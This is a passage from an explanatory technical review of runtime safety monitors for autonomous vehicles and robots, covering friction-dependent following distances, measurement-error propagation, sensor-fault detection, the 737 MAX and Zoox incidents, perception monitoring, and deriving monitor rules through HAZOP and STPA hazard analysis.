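Anything that uses up grip then directly lengthens the stopping distance. Koopman and colleagues explain that a slope does this because the car presses less firmly on the road and, on the way down, gravity pulls against the brakes. On a descent of angle *θ*, the maximum deceleration is *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*). If the limit is 4 m/s² on the flat, it falls to 3.0 on a 10 per cent descent. A bend has a similar effect because braking and turning share the same total grip. At 20 m/s, a bend with a radius of 150 metres needs 2.7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which leaves about 3.0 of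 the original 4 for braking. Either this descent or this bend raises the required distance from 40.4 metres to 58.8 if the lead car is already on a flat, straight stretch and can still brake at 8 m/s².

On ice, the difference in braking between the two cars matters as much as the road itself. If both cars can brake at only 1.4 m/s², the formula requires a gap of about 25 metres, less than in the original example, because the lead car can't stop quickly either. If the lead car is on a clear patch and brakes at 8 m/s² while the car behind is still on ice, the required gap is about 143 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on a single snowy road, when the lead car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. A weather report or an average friction value for the road would not reveal the difference.

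Koopman and colleagues also calculated the following distance required at 25 m/s for different combinations of braking. If the lead car can brake at up to 1 *g*, a following car that is sure of at least 0.6 *g* needs 40.5 metres, while one that is sure of only 0.05 *g* needs 695 metres. A single fixed distance would be either unsafe on ice or far too long on a dry road, so they suggest splitting the operating domain into many small regions, each with its own limits.

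Another approach is to estimate the friction during the journey. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. Every two seconds, a neural network labelled the road dry, wet or snowy from the front-camera image, and the car's braking, steering and following limits were adjusted to match. The limits also added following distance when fog, rain or darkness reduced visibility. In 18 runs on snow with a lead car that braked hard to a stop, the car with adaptive limits succeeded every time, while a car that kept the dry-road limits succeeded in half. The second car usually kept enough distance to stop, but it failed mainly because its braking and steering limits were too high for snow, so it braked and steered too hard and slid out of its lane.

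The network labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4 per cent of test images, though these came from the same simulator as its training images. A monitor that used such labels would have the network in its trusted base, because labelling snow as "dry" would bring back the original fault. Even a correct label doesn't settle which friction coefficient to use. Yang and colleagues gave snow a coefficient of 0.2, while Groß and colleagues gave it 0.4. With the other values in the example unchanged, the required distance is 98 metres at 0.2 and 40 metres at 0.4.

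Opposite errors in the friction estimate are also dangerous for the two cars. If the monitor overestimates the friction under the following car, it requires too small a gap. Groß and colleagues point out that for the lead car the dangerous error is an underestimate, because the monitor then overestimates that car's stopping distance. A single friction estimate for the road therefore cannot be cautious for both cars.

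Groß and colleagues simulated lorries driving in convoy to test what a monitor would gain by estimating the lead vehicle's friction instead of always assuming the highest possible value. The estimator, a simulated stand-in for a machine-learning model, produced a range of friction values with probabilities. The monitor then used a value that the true friction would exceed at most once in 100,000 cases, or once in a million if no human was supervising. This cut the average required distance from 14.7 metres to 10.4 with a response time of 0.1 seconds, and from 33.4 to 29.0 with a response time of 0.8 seconds. However, Groß and colleagues assumed the distribution of the estimator's errors instead of measuring it. Such an assumption is least reliable for rare large errors, and a probability of one in a million depends heavily on those errors.

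### Carrying errors through a calculation

So far, each error has entered the rule directly. But most monitors first combine many readings, for instance to work out a robot's position from its movements, and this combines their errors too. The result depends on whether the errors change from one reading to the next.

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, use an error model based on an international standard, ISO 5725. It splits the error of a sensor into a fixed offset and a random part:

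reading = true value + *Δ* + *ε*.

The offset *Δ* is unknown but the same for every reading, as with a badly calibrated sensor. The random part *ε* varies between readings. The engineer specifies only the maximum size of each.

The simplest way to track such errors is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with the range of values it could have. To subtract one range from another, the monitor takes the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, then the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second. This is correct for two unrelated quantities. But suppose *x* lies between −10 and 10 and the monitor computes *x* − *x*. The answer must be zero. Interval arithmetic gives

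[−10, 10] − [−10, 10] = [−20, 20],

because it has no record that both ranges describe the same number.

The problem with *x* − *x* also arises whenever a monitor subtracts two readings from one sensor with a fixed offset. Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid it with *slack variables*. A slack variable is a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the monitor carries it through the calculation without replacing it with a range. The uncertain value becomes *x* + 10*e*, where *x* now stands for the reading and *e* is the slack variable. Subtracting (*x* + 10*e*) from itself leaves exactly zero. The monitor works out the range only at the end, when it has to compare the result with a limit, by letting each remaining slack variable vary from −1 to 1.

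The choice between slack variables and interval arithmetic can change the required following distance enough to matter on the road. Suppose a car travelling at exactly 20 m/s calculates the lead car's speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. Both readings share a fixed offset of up to 0.5 metres, and each has a random error of up to 0.1 metres. With slack variables, the offset cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the other. The random errors can still add up to 0.2 metres, which over 0.1 seconds gives a speed error of up to 2 m/s. With interval arithmetic, each reading is uncertain by 0.6 metres, so the speed error can reach 12 m/s. If the calculated speed is 20 m/s, a cautious monitor must therefore assume the lead car is doing 18 m/s with slack variables and 8 m/s with intervals. The resulting RSS distances are 45.1 metres with slack variables and 61.4 metres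 with intervals.

### A robot in a warehouse

Finkbeiner and colleagues built slack variables into RLola, an extension of the monitoring language Lola. An engineer writes equations that calculate values such as a position from incoming readings, and conditions that raise an alarm. Their main example is a warehouse robot that moves on rails in a few fixed directions, so the direction of each move is known exactly. The distance is uncertain, with an offset of up to 0.9 and a random error of up to 0.1 (in metres, say). The monitor adds up the moves to find the robot's position, and both coordinates should stay between 1 and 5.

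Suppose the sensor reports a move of 4 metres along the *x*-axis and then one of 2 metres back. The offset enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out, and the position is

*x* = 2 + 0.1*e*₁ − 0.1*e*₂,

which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between 0 and 4 and cannot exclude that the robot is outside its area.

Every reading adds another slack variable, and these would eventually fill the monitor's memory. For movement on rails, the monitor can often merge them. If ten moves in the same direction each contribute a random error of up to 0.1 either way, their sum can be anything between −1 and 1, so one slack variable can replace the ten, and the monitor only has to count the moves. Finkbeiner and colleagues identify a class of monitoring programs for which this merging loses no precision and memory use stays constant.

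In Finkbeiner and colleagues' example, the robot's first move is diagonal, with a reading of 1.131. The *x*-coordinate is then between 0.09 and 1.51, so about 64 per cent of the range is below the limit of 1. They set the monitor to raise the alarm only if more than 65 per cent of the range was outside the limit, so it raises no alarm here. It also raises none at the fifth point, where part of the range is again outside.

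They checked the same recording afterwards with a solver, which searches for numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. It looked for errors within the stated bounds that would place the robot inside its area at every point. For the robot to have been inside after the first move, the true distance must have been at least 1.414, which is 0.283 more than the reading. The random error can explain at most 0.1 of this, so the sensor's offset must have made it read at least 0.183 too short. But the offset is the same for all readings, and the fifth reading rules out such an offset if the robot was inside then too. Measurement error could explain either reading on its own but not both, so the robot must have left its area at least once.

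The live monitor misses this because it judges each moment separately and discards old equations to keep its memory use constant. The solver keeps all the equations and takes longer as a result. On a record of about 5,500 events from a real car journey, it had not finished after an hour. It is suited to examining recordings, for example after a near miss, but is much too slow to decide whether a robot should stop now.

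### Choosing when to raise the alarm

When the range of possible values straddles a limit, the true value could be on either side. RLola lets the engineer set a threshold *p* for the share of the range that must lie beyond the limit before the monitor raises an alarm. If *p* is zero, any possible violation triggers the alarm. The monitor then catches every violation, provided the error bounds are correct, but it also raises false alarms when a robot is inside its area but close to the edge. A threshold of 65 per cent avoids many of these false alarms but misses some violations. At that threshold, the warehouse robot could have been 0.9 metres outside its area after the first move without triggering an alarm.

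The share is also not a probability, because the error bounds give the maximum size of the offset but not how likely each value is. Even if 64 per cent of the range is below the limit, the chance of a violation is not necessarily 64 per cent.

A little algebra shows a less obvious drawback of high thresholds. Let *c* be the middle of the range, *r* half its width and *K* a lower limit such as the 1 in the example. The monitor raises the alarm when

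*c* < *K* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*.

If *p* is zero, the alarm goes off while the middle of the range is still a distance *r* inside the limit, so greater measurement uncertainty makes the monitor intervene earlier. At 50 per cent, the width of the range doesn't affect when the alarm goes off. At 65 per cent, the alarm doesn't go off until the middle is 0.3*r* outside the limit, so greater uncertainty makes the monitor intervene later, which is the opposite of what most safety rules require. A threshold above 50 per cent makes sense only if an unnecessary intervention would do more harm than a late one.

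A threshold of zero eventually stops being useful, because the range of possible positions grows with every move. After more than 20 moves along the *x*-axis, random errors alone make the range wider than the robot's 4-metre area, so the alarm will sound wherever the robot is. Changing the threshold does not help much at that point. The monitor needs a new position measurement, for instance from a marker on the floor.

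A monitor can also tolerate less measurement error when the system normally operates close to a limit. Finkbeiner and colleagues checked whether the recorded car journey met the conditions for an official emissions test. One condition was that the car must not exceed 145 km/h for more than 3 per cent of its motorway time. The driver had spent a lot of time near 140 km/h, where a measurement error of 4 per cent is enough to cross the limit. With larger or more frequent errors, the monitor could no longer confirm that the trip was valid.

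All this relies on the error bounds. Koopman and colleagues caution that no bound on random noise is completely certain, because a string of extreme readings is always possible. Taking more readings makes a misleading string less likely, but a car that may have to brake within a fraction of a second can't wait for many readings.

### Simplifying the range without missing violations

If a robot can turn freely, the monitor can no longer merge slack variables exactly, because each error shifts the position in a different direction. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. The set of possible positions starts as a single point. The first slack variable stretches it into a line, the second sweeps the line into a parallelogram, and each further one adds another pair of sides. The resulting shape is called a *zonotope* and is always symmetrical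 about its centre. To save memory, the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler zonotope that has the same centre and contains the old one. There are several methods for this *reduction*. The crudest draws a box around the shape, which loses the relationship between the errors in *x* and *y*.

Reduction widens the range without moving its middle. By the inequality above, a wider range can add false alarms but can't hide a violation when the threshold is 50 per cent or less. The reverse is true when the threshold is 50 per cent or more. In simulated runs of a freely turning robot with a threshold of 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate was 6.6 per cent with boxes and 2.5 per cent with the best method.

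Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, tested the technique on a harder case, a simulated five-joint robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region. When the monitor used just one of four reduction methods throughout, it raised false alarms on 29.7 to 62.1 per cent of safe readings, depending on the method. Letting it switch to whichever method gave the tightest result at that moment cut the rate to 1.96 per cent, and predicting the next few readings as well cut it to 1.78 per cent. A small neural network trained to imitate such choices was much faster but had a false-alarm rate of 5.08 per cent, while a vote among three networks had a rate of 1.92 per cent.

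The method that the monitor selected most often, about 85 per cent of the time, had one of the worst rates when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that it works poorly on awkward shapes and that an occasional step with another method fixes the shape first.

The monitor missed no violation in about 700,000 readings. The theory predicts this because every method the network can choose produces a shape that contains the old one. A bad choice makes the monitor less precise but cannot make it miss a violation, so the network stays outside the trusted base, like the controller's snow filter in certified control.

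These rates are measured against an identical monitor that never simplifies its zonotope, not against the arm's true position, so they include the false alarms that simplification adds but exclude those caused by the sensor errors themselves. The arm's monitor takes ten readings a second, so a rate of 1.78 per cent means roughly one false alarm for every six seconds of safe operation. Many of these probably cluster when the arm is near the forbidden region, and an arm that stopped at each one would get little work done there.

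## Detecting unreliable signals and responding to them

An error margin helps a monitor only while the true value lies within that margin of the sensor's reading. If a distance sensor freezes at 40 metres while the car closes in on a lorry, no sensible margin is large enough to cover the error. The monitor then has to detect that the reading is unusable and choose an action without it.

### How each fault shows

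The example in the table is the gap to the vehicle ahead. A checksum is a number calculated from a message. If the message changes, it no longer matches the checksum.

| Fault | How it shows | Checks that can catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | No reading arrives, or the message numbers skip | Time limit; message counter | A one-off message that the monitor had no reason to expect |
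| Frozen data | The same value repeats | Time of measurement; comparison with the car's motion | A frozen value with a fresh timestamp |
| Late data | The values are right but old | Timestamp and age limit | Clocks that disagree |
| Altered data | Impossible values or sudden jumps | Range and rate limits; checksum | A believable error that arose before the checksum |
| Blocked sensor | Few reflections, or a blurred image | Missing reflections from the road; a second sensor | Smoke that blocks both sensors |
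| Confidently wrong perception | Often no sign at all | Consistency over time; a different type of sensor | An object that perception misses in every frame |

A range limit rejects impossible values, such as a gap of −2 metres to the vehicle ahead. A rate limit flags changes that are too fast. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor takes ten readings a second, the gap can shrink by at most 2 metres between readings, unless the vehicle ahead is reversing. A drop from 40 metres to 30 is therefore either a fault or another car cutting in. The monitor shouldn't simply discard the new reading, because a car cutting in is a reason to brake. Rate limits also miss slow drift. If a sensor's error grows by 10 centimetres a second, it never comes near the limit, but after three minutes its error is 18 metres.

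A frozen reading stays within both limits. Real readings usually vary in the last digit, so a long run of identical values is suspicious, but a coarse sensor can produce the same pattern in a traffic queue. A timestamp is better evidence if the sensor adds it when it takes the measurement. If the computer that forwards the readings adds it, a frozen value gets a new timestamp every cycle. The monitor can also check the measured gap against the closing speed. If radar shows the car closing at 5 m/s, the gap must shrink by half a metre per reading, so a constant gap means that one of the two signals is wrong.

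A monitor with two sensors for the same quantity can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty sensor. With three, it can take the middle value, which always lies within the range of the good readings if at most one sensor is faulty. The method fails when a common cause corrupts two sensors in the same way.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) seemed too high. MCAS had the main parts of a monitor (a signal, a rule and an automatic intervention), although it did not supervise an AI system.

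On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), MCAS took its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics installed that sensor, but the defect was not fully recorded and nobody fixed it. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on a false angle-of-attack reading.

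MCAS thus produced a false alarm, and the intervention itself was dangerous. The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and comparing the two would have exposed the fault. Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. The new version also activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots can always override it with the control column. These last two changes limit the harm if both sensors give the same wrong value.

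Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree makes sense because the pilots can normally fly the aircraft without it. The same choice would be wrong for an obstacle monitor. If LiDAR shows something in the road and radar doesn't, the car should at least slow down.

### Rules that a bad channel defeats

Many rules concern a sequence of events instead of a single reading, so one missing message can change the verdict. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, worked out which rules a monitor can still check despite such errors. The channel they consider can lose messages, repeat them, swap neighbouring ones or change one message into another, and the monitor gets no sign that this has happened. They call a verdict *trustworthy* if the monitor can reach it only when the original messages would have led to the same verdict.

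Suppose a monitor checks the rule "nobody enters the cell" for a fenced robot cell. Its alarms are trustworthy even if messages get lost, because losing messages can't create a report of a person. But if the only message about a person is lost, the monitor raises no alarm, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that nobody entered. Repeated or swapped messages do no harm, because the monitor only checks whether a message about a person appears.

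The rule "the door must close before the arm starts" is more fragile. If the arm starts first and that message gets lost, the monitor receives only "door closed" and reports that the rule was followed. If the door closes first and that message gets lost, the monitor raises a false alarm. Swapping the two messages also reverses the verdict. This rule therefore can't be monitored over a channel that loses or reorders messages, even if the monitor's code is perfect. If the channel can change any message into any other, no verdict is trustworthy for any rule that allows more than one verdict.

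Kauffman and colleagues also proved that a rule that withstands one such error withstands any number of them. Suppose two losses together could change a verdict. The verdict must then change at one of the two losses. The system could have sent the sequence as it stood just before that loss, so a single loss would have been enough. The result covers whether errors can change a verdict, not how often they do, so even a channel that loses one message in a million can cause a wrong verdict on the door.

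To find out how much this matters in practice, Kauffman and colleagues classified the rules in an earlier survey of specifications. Among rules that applied to a whole run, 37.2 per cent concerned whether an event occurs, like the rule about people in the cell. Another 56.8 per cent were rules such as "every request eventually gets a response". No finite observation can settle these, because the response might still come. Adding a deadline solves that problem but makes the rule depend on a clock. The remaining 5.9 per cent concerned order, like the rule about the door, and these reliably withstand only repeated messages. (Kauffman and colleagues swap the last two shares in their text, but the survey found response rules to be by far the most common.)

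Engineers can often improve the channel. A checksum lets the monitor reject altered messages, message numbers reveal gaps, and timestamps let it restore the order. Engineers can also design the monitor so that a lost message causes a false alarm instead of a missed hazard. For example, the monitor can intercept every command to the robot arm and let the arm start only after a recent "cell empty" message. If that message is lost, the arm stays still.

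Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, made the opposite choice, designing monitors that never raise a false alarm because of lost events and that miss as few violations as possible under that constraint. This seems better suited to finding software bugs than to protecting people. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, note that in practice lost drone telemetry can cause spurious readings, and that engineers have dealt with these by tuning their monitors by hand. They present a logic for stating and comparing results like those of Kauffman and colleagues.

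### Why a monitor needs the verdict "unknown"

Bollig calls a rule true if it holds in every run that fits the observations, false if it fails in every such run, and undecided otherwise. By this definition, "nobody enters the cell" is undecided on every normal day, because somebody might still enter later. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever a rule was undecided would never let it work. The monitor instead needs a verdict of *unknown* for when its signals don't settle whether the rule holds right now.

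Without this verdict, a programmer has to turn a missing reading into an ordinary yes or no, which is easy to do by accident. Most programming languages can mark an invalid number as NaN, short for "not a number", and any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Suppose one monitor brakes if the gap is less than 40 metres, and another proceeds only if the gap is at least 40 metres. They behave identically for every valid number, but when the gap is NaN, the first does not brake and the second does not proceed.

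### Monitors that watch perception

The hardest faults to detect are those in which every signal looks normal. The detector in Yang and Wang's simulator labelled pedestrians as statues with high confidence, and no timestamp check or range limit would have caught that. The confidence score doesn't help much either. Many networks calculate it with softmax, a formula that scales the outputs so that they add up to one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that softmax was never designed to produce meaningful probabilities and that the scores are often too high.

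The survey groups perception monitors by what they check. Some check the image before the network processes it. Ordinary image processing can detect water drops, unusual noise or poor lighting, but it misses subtler changes, such as an overturned lorry. Other monitors compare activity inside the network with patterns recorded during training. Researchers haven't agreed on which layers to monitor, and the best choice varies between datasets.

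Monitors can also check the network's output. One design that the survey describes looks for flicker, meaning objects that keep appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so one who vanishes from the middle of an empty road is probably still there. This check can't find a pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame. Comparing the outputs of several networks might, but it takes more computing time, and the networks may all miss the same pedestrian.

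Another sensor gives the monitor information that the network didn't use. Researchers have compared LiDAR points with the network's division of an image into regions such as road and vehicles, and have used a second camera to find objects the network missed. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons powerful for checking shape and position. The comparisons help little with pure classification, because a distance reading can't distinguish a person from a statue.

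It is hard to say how well these methods work. In earlier research, Ferreira and colleagues tested several of them, and some performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. This may be partly because many researchers test whether a monitor recognises unusual images, although a network can handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to test whether monitors catch the network's actual errors. Methods based on confidence scores seem to be worse at this.

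Common benchmarks are also lenient for a vehicle. One measures how many bad inputs a monitor catches while accepting 95 per cent of good ones. At ten good images a second, such a monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

### A robotaxi in smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed. First responders then placed the first traffic cones at the scene, across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

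Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July that better detects and responds to heavy smoke. The company found no similar events in its records. But The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the recall came just after the regulator complained of a "clear pattern" across the industry, which included vehicles failing to recognise smoke and flares.

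The recall report gives no technical cause, so it is unclear how the perception software interpreted the smoke, but the checks in the table could easily miss a case like this. Cameras and LiDAR can work normally in smoke and deliver fresh readings with values in the usual range, but they can't see as far. A monitor could test for this by looking for expected reflections, such as those from the road surface 40 metres ahead or a building on the map. If nothing beyond 15 metres comes back, the monitor should treat the road beyond that point as unknown instead of clear. The car could then choose a safe speed, but keeping it out of a fire scene would also require a rule about what smoke may mean.

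### Asking whether the error matters

Many perception errors are harmless. A car that overlooks a parked van on a side street doesn't need to brake for it. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, built an early monitor that intervenes only if an error makes the planned route more dangerous:

1. A separate component detects a perception failure and identifies it, for instance a vehicle that the radar found but the camera missed.
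2. The monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the missing vehicle.
3. A neural network predicts 1,000 possible futures for each scene, and the monitor gives each future a risk score based on how close the vehicles come and how they are moving.
4. The monitor compares the two sets of scores.

Let *A* be the score in the scene as perceived and *B* the score in the alternative scene. The monitor sets a threshold *θ* that nearly all values of *A* stay below, 99 per cent of them in the best version. It then estimates

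*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*),

the probability that the alternative scene is risky given that the perceived one is not. It raises the alarm if it can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that *R* is above 0.9. If perception has correctly detected a car cutting in but misjudged a distant cyclist, both scenes are about equally risky and the alarm stays off.

Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios, of which 24 led to a collision. The best version warned of 22 of these, an average of 4.7 seconds ahead, and raised five false alarms in the other 76 scenarios. A more cautious method, which assumed that other vehicles might try to hit the car, warned of 23 collisions, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. However, the researchers made each alternative scene by adding small errors to the true scene, such as 0.2 metres in position, so the monitor started with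 almost the right answer.

It also needed 0.29 seconds per decision, mostly to predict the futures. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) replaced everything after the first step with one neural network that runs 42 times a second and can also suggest a safer route. To train it, they deleted a vehicle from a recorded scene, planned a route through the incomplete scene and scored that route in the complete one. In tests, the network raised false alarms on 8.1 per cent of safe plans and missed 8.5 per cent of unsafe ones. Missing about one unsafe plan in twelve is a lot for a last safeguard, though a newer network might well do better.

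### Every check needs another signal

Both methods start after something else has detected the perception failure. Antonante and colleagues assume that at least one part of the perception system produced a correct output. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that a perception monitor can estimate the missing vehicle's position and speed. If that monitor were always right, the car could drive using its estimates.

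The same difficulty affects simpler checks. A monitor can check LiDAR against radar, and radar against the car's own speed, but the speed comes from wheel sensors that can also fail. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a NASA example in which a camera and a neural network keep an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of a runway. He and Schumann had two networks, each more accurate on a different side of the line. Their monitor activates the network that suits the conditions and, if neither is good enough, switches to a conventional fallback. But which network is better depends partly on the aircraft's position, which the networks are meant to estimate. The monitor can also use the navigation system, but as He and Schumann acknowledge, none of its signals contains the true position.

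Some faults cannot be detected by any monitor. Bollig gives an example of a system whose faulty and fault-free runs produce exactly the same observations. In another of his examples, the fault always shows eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes, so a monitor may detect it too late for a car that must brake within half a second.

The chain of checks has to end in an assumption, and designers can choose one they can test. For example, engineers can use maintenance records and bad-weather trials to test the assumption that no more than one of three sensors fails at a time. The assumption that perception is correct is much harder to test. It also helps if the last signal in the chain comes from a simple component such as a wheel sensor, which can fail in far fewer ways than a neural network.

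### Choosing a response

Sometimes the system can replace the doubtful signal with a backup sensor or a less specific statement. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that if a network can't decide between "car" and "truck", the system could fall back on "vehicle", which is enough for many rules. If no replacement exists, the monitor has to act while the verdict is unknown.

The mildest option is to hold the last good value. Suppose two cars are doing 20 m/s and the gap reading disappears just as the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 4*t*² metres in *t* seconds, which is 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. Holding the value is nearly harmless for a few cycles but soon becomes dangerous, so the monitor needs a strict time limit and must include that time when it calculates the required gap. In the RSS example,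 allowing for half a second of missing readings raises the response time from 0.5 seconds to 1 second and the required gap from 40.4 metres to 56.5 metres.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. A car that can detect obstacles only up to 10 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (26 km/h) or less. On a motorway, a car at that speed is a hazard to the traffic behind. Stopping there is worse, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Where a vehicle stops also matters on a city street, as when the Zoox vehicle came to rest inside a fire scene.

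Handing control to a person is dangerous when there is little time to respond. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. A car at 20 m/s covers 60 metres in three seconds, and in smoke its driver may see no further than the camera. Zoox's remote employee had an easier task because the vehicle had already stopped.

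For a road vehicle, it therefore seems sensible to combine these responses by holding the last value for a few tenths of a second, slowing down, stopping somewhere suitable, and only then calling a person. The monitor also needs a rule for starting again. Zoox had recalled its software a year earlier because a stopped vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The monitor should release the brakes only when a current reading shows the space is empty, not merely when a detection is missing.

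## Deriving the rules from hazard analysis and from incidents

A monitor with perfect signals still does nothing about a hazard that no rule covers. Designers therefore try to list the hazards before a system goes into service, and extend the list when something goes wrong later. The work before service usually has five steps:

1. List the *losses* to prevent, such as injuries or damage.
2. List the hazards that could lead to each loss.
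3. Find the *unsafe actions* that could create each hazard, including failures to act.
4. Write a *safety objective* for each hazard in ordinary language.
5. Translate the objective into a condition on signals that the monitor has, and choose a fallback.

In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, Masson (2019) used a procedure of this kind on a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of airport runway lights. The robot's light sensor sits on an arm that sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. The robot works at night, and the operator stands at the end of the runway with a tablet and can't see it.

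One possible loss is a collision with an aircraft, and a hazard arises if the robot enters a part of the airfield that is closed to it. Continuing to drive towards such a zone is an unsafe action. The objective is to keep the robot out of prohibited zones. The monitor checks that the distance to the nearest prohibited zone stays above a threshold, and the robot stops if it does not. At 1.4 m/s, the top speed for measuring, the robot needs about a metre to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s². The designer adds the usual allowances for reaction time and measurement error.

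### HAZOP and STPA on the airport robot

Finding hazards and unsafe actions takes imagination, and engineers use structured methods to prompt it. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Analysts go through a description of how the system should work and combine each element with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what the deviation would mean, what it could cause and how severe the result would be.

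Masson used HAZOP-UML, a version of HAZOP for robots. Its elements come from diagrams of how the robot and its operator interact. The table shows three of the results.

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loads the map | Other than | The map is the wrong one | The robot drives through a prohibited zone | Mark the zones so that the robot can detect them without the map; monitor the distance to them |
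| Robot moves to runway 1 | Other than | It moves to another runway | It collides with a plane on an open runway | The control tower approves the mission; the operator checks the runway |
| Robot follows the line of lights | No | It leaves the line | It hits a lamp | Add collision avoidance |

The wrong map would cause a common-cause failure if the monitor relied on it too. Physical markings give the monitor a signal that doesn't depend on the map.

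Applying the guide words to the 47 messages and 24 conditions in the diagrams produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts found a meaningful interpretation for 226 of these and judged that 97 could do some harm. They derived ten hazards from the analysis.

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. Analysts draw a diagram of which component controls which, then ask of each command how it could be unsafe. There are four standard possibilities. For the airport robot's command to stop, they might give these results:

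- *The command is missing.* The robot drives on into a prohibited zone.
- *The command itself does harm.* The robot stops on a runway where an aircraft has to make an emergency landing.
- *The timing is wrong.* The robot stops only after it has crossed the boundary.
- *The duration is wrong.* The robot sets off again while someone is still in front of it.

Analysts using STPA have to consider that stopping, the most common fallback, can itself be a hazard. Masson cites a study of accidents between people and robots in which most victims were crushed against an object. Switching off the robot while the person is pinned keeps them trapped.

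### From a list of hazards to a set of rules

The hazards and objectives identified with HAZOP and STPA are written in ordinary language. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for turning them into monitor rules, which Masson applied to the airport robot.

The engineer first writes each objective as a condition on signals, such as "speed below the limit". The method then divides the range of each signal into classes. For speed, these are well below the limit, within a margin just below it, and at or above it. A state that breaks the condition is *catastrophic*, and a state that could lead to a catastrophic one in a single step is a *warning state*.

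Next, the engineer describes each intervention the monitor can make, including its effect and the conditions under which it works. For example, braking prevents the speed from rising further, but the engineer can rely on it only if the speed has just entered the margin. If the monitor brakes later, the speed may already be too close to the limit for the brakes to act in time.

A program then searches for a set of interventions that makes every catastrophic state unreachable. The set must also leave the robot able to reach all the other states, which rules out a monitor that never lets it move. Finally, the engineer checks that the rules for different hazards don't conflict. Masson's example is a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car ahead and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. Both could apply at once in dense traffic.

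For the speed limit, the program finds the obvious rule of braking as soon as the speed enters the margin. The method is more useful when the search fails, as it did in an earlier case with a Kuka factory robot, a mobile platform with an arm that must not be extended at high speed. When the monitor could only brake, the search found no acceptable rule, because braking in the margin would also stop the robot from driving fast with its arm folded. The engineers added a way to block the arm, so the monitor could brake if the arm was extended and keep it folded otherwise.

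Another rule prohibited the Kuka robot from tilting a box too far while gripping it. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't stop the robot from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. At first the team weakened the rule to allow tilting in the storage area, where objects would not fall far. A later design kept the original rule by letting the monitor lock the gripper.

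The search doesn't scale well. When Masson modelled several obstacles around the airport robot at once, the model had 94 warning states. The thorough version of the search took too long, and a faster one found nothing in four minutes. Masson then wrote the rule by hand, and a model checker (a program that examines every state a model can reach) confirmed that it was safe within the model.

### Testing STPA rules on emergency braking

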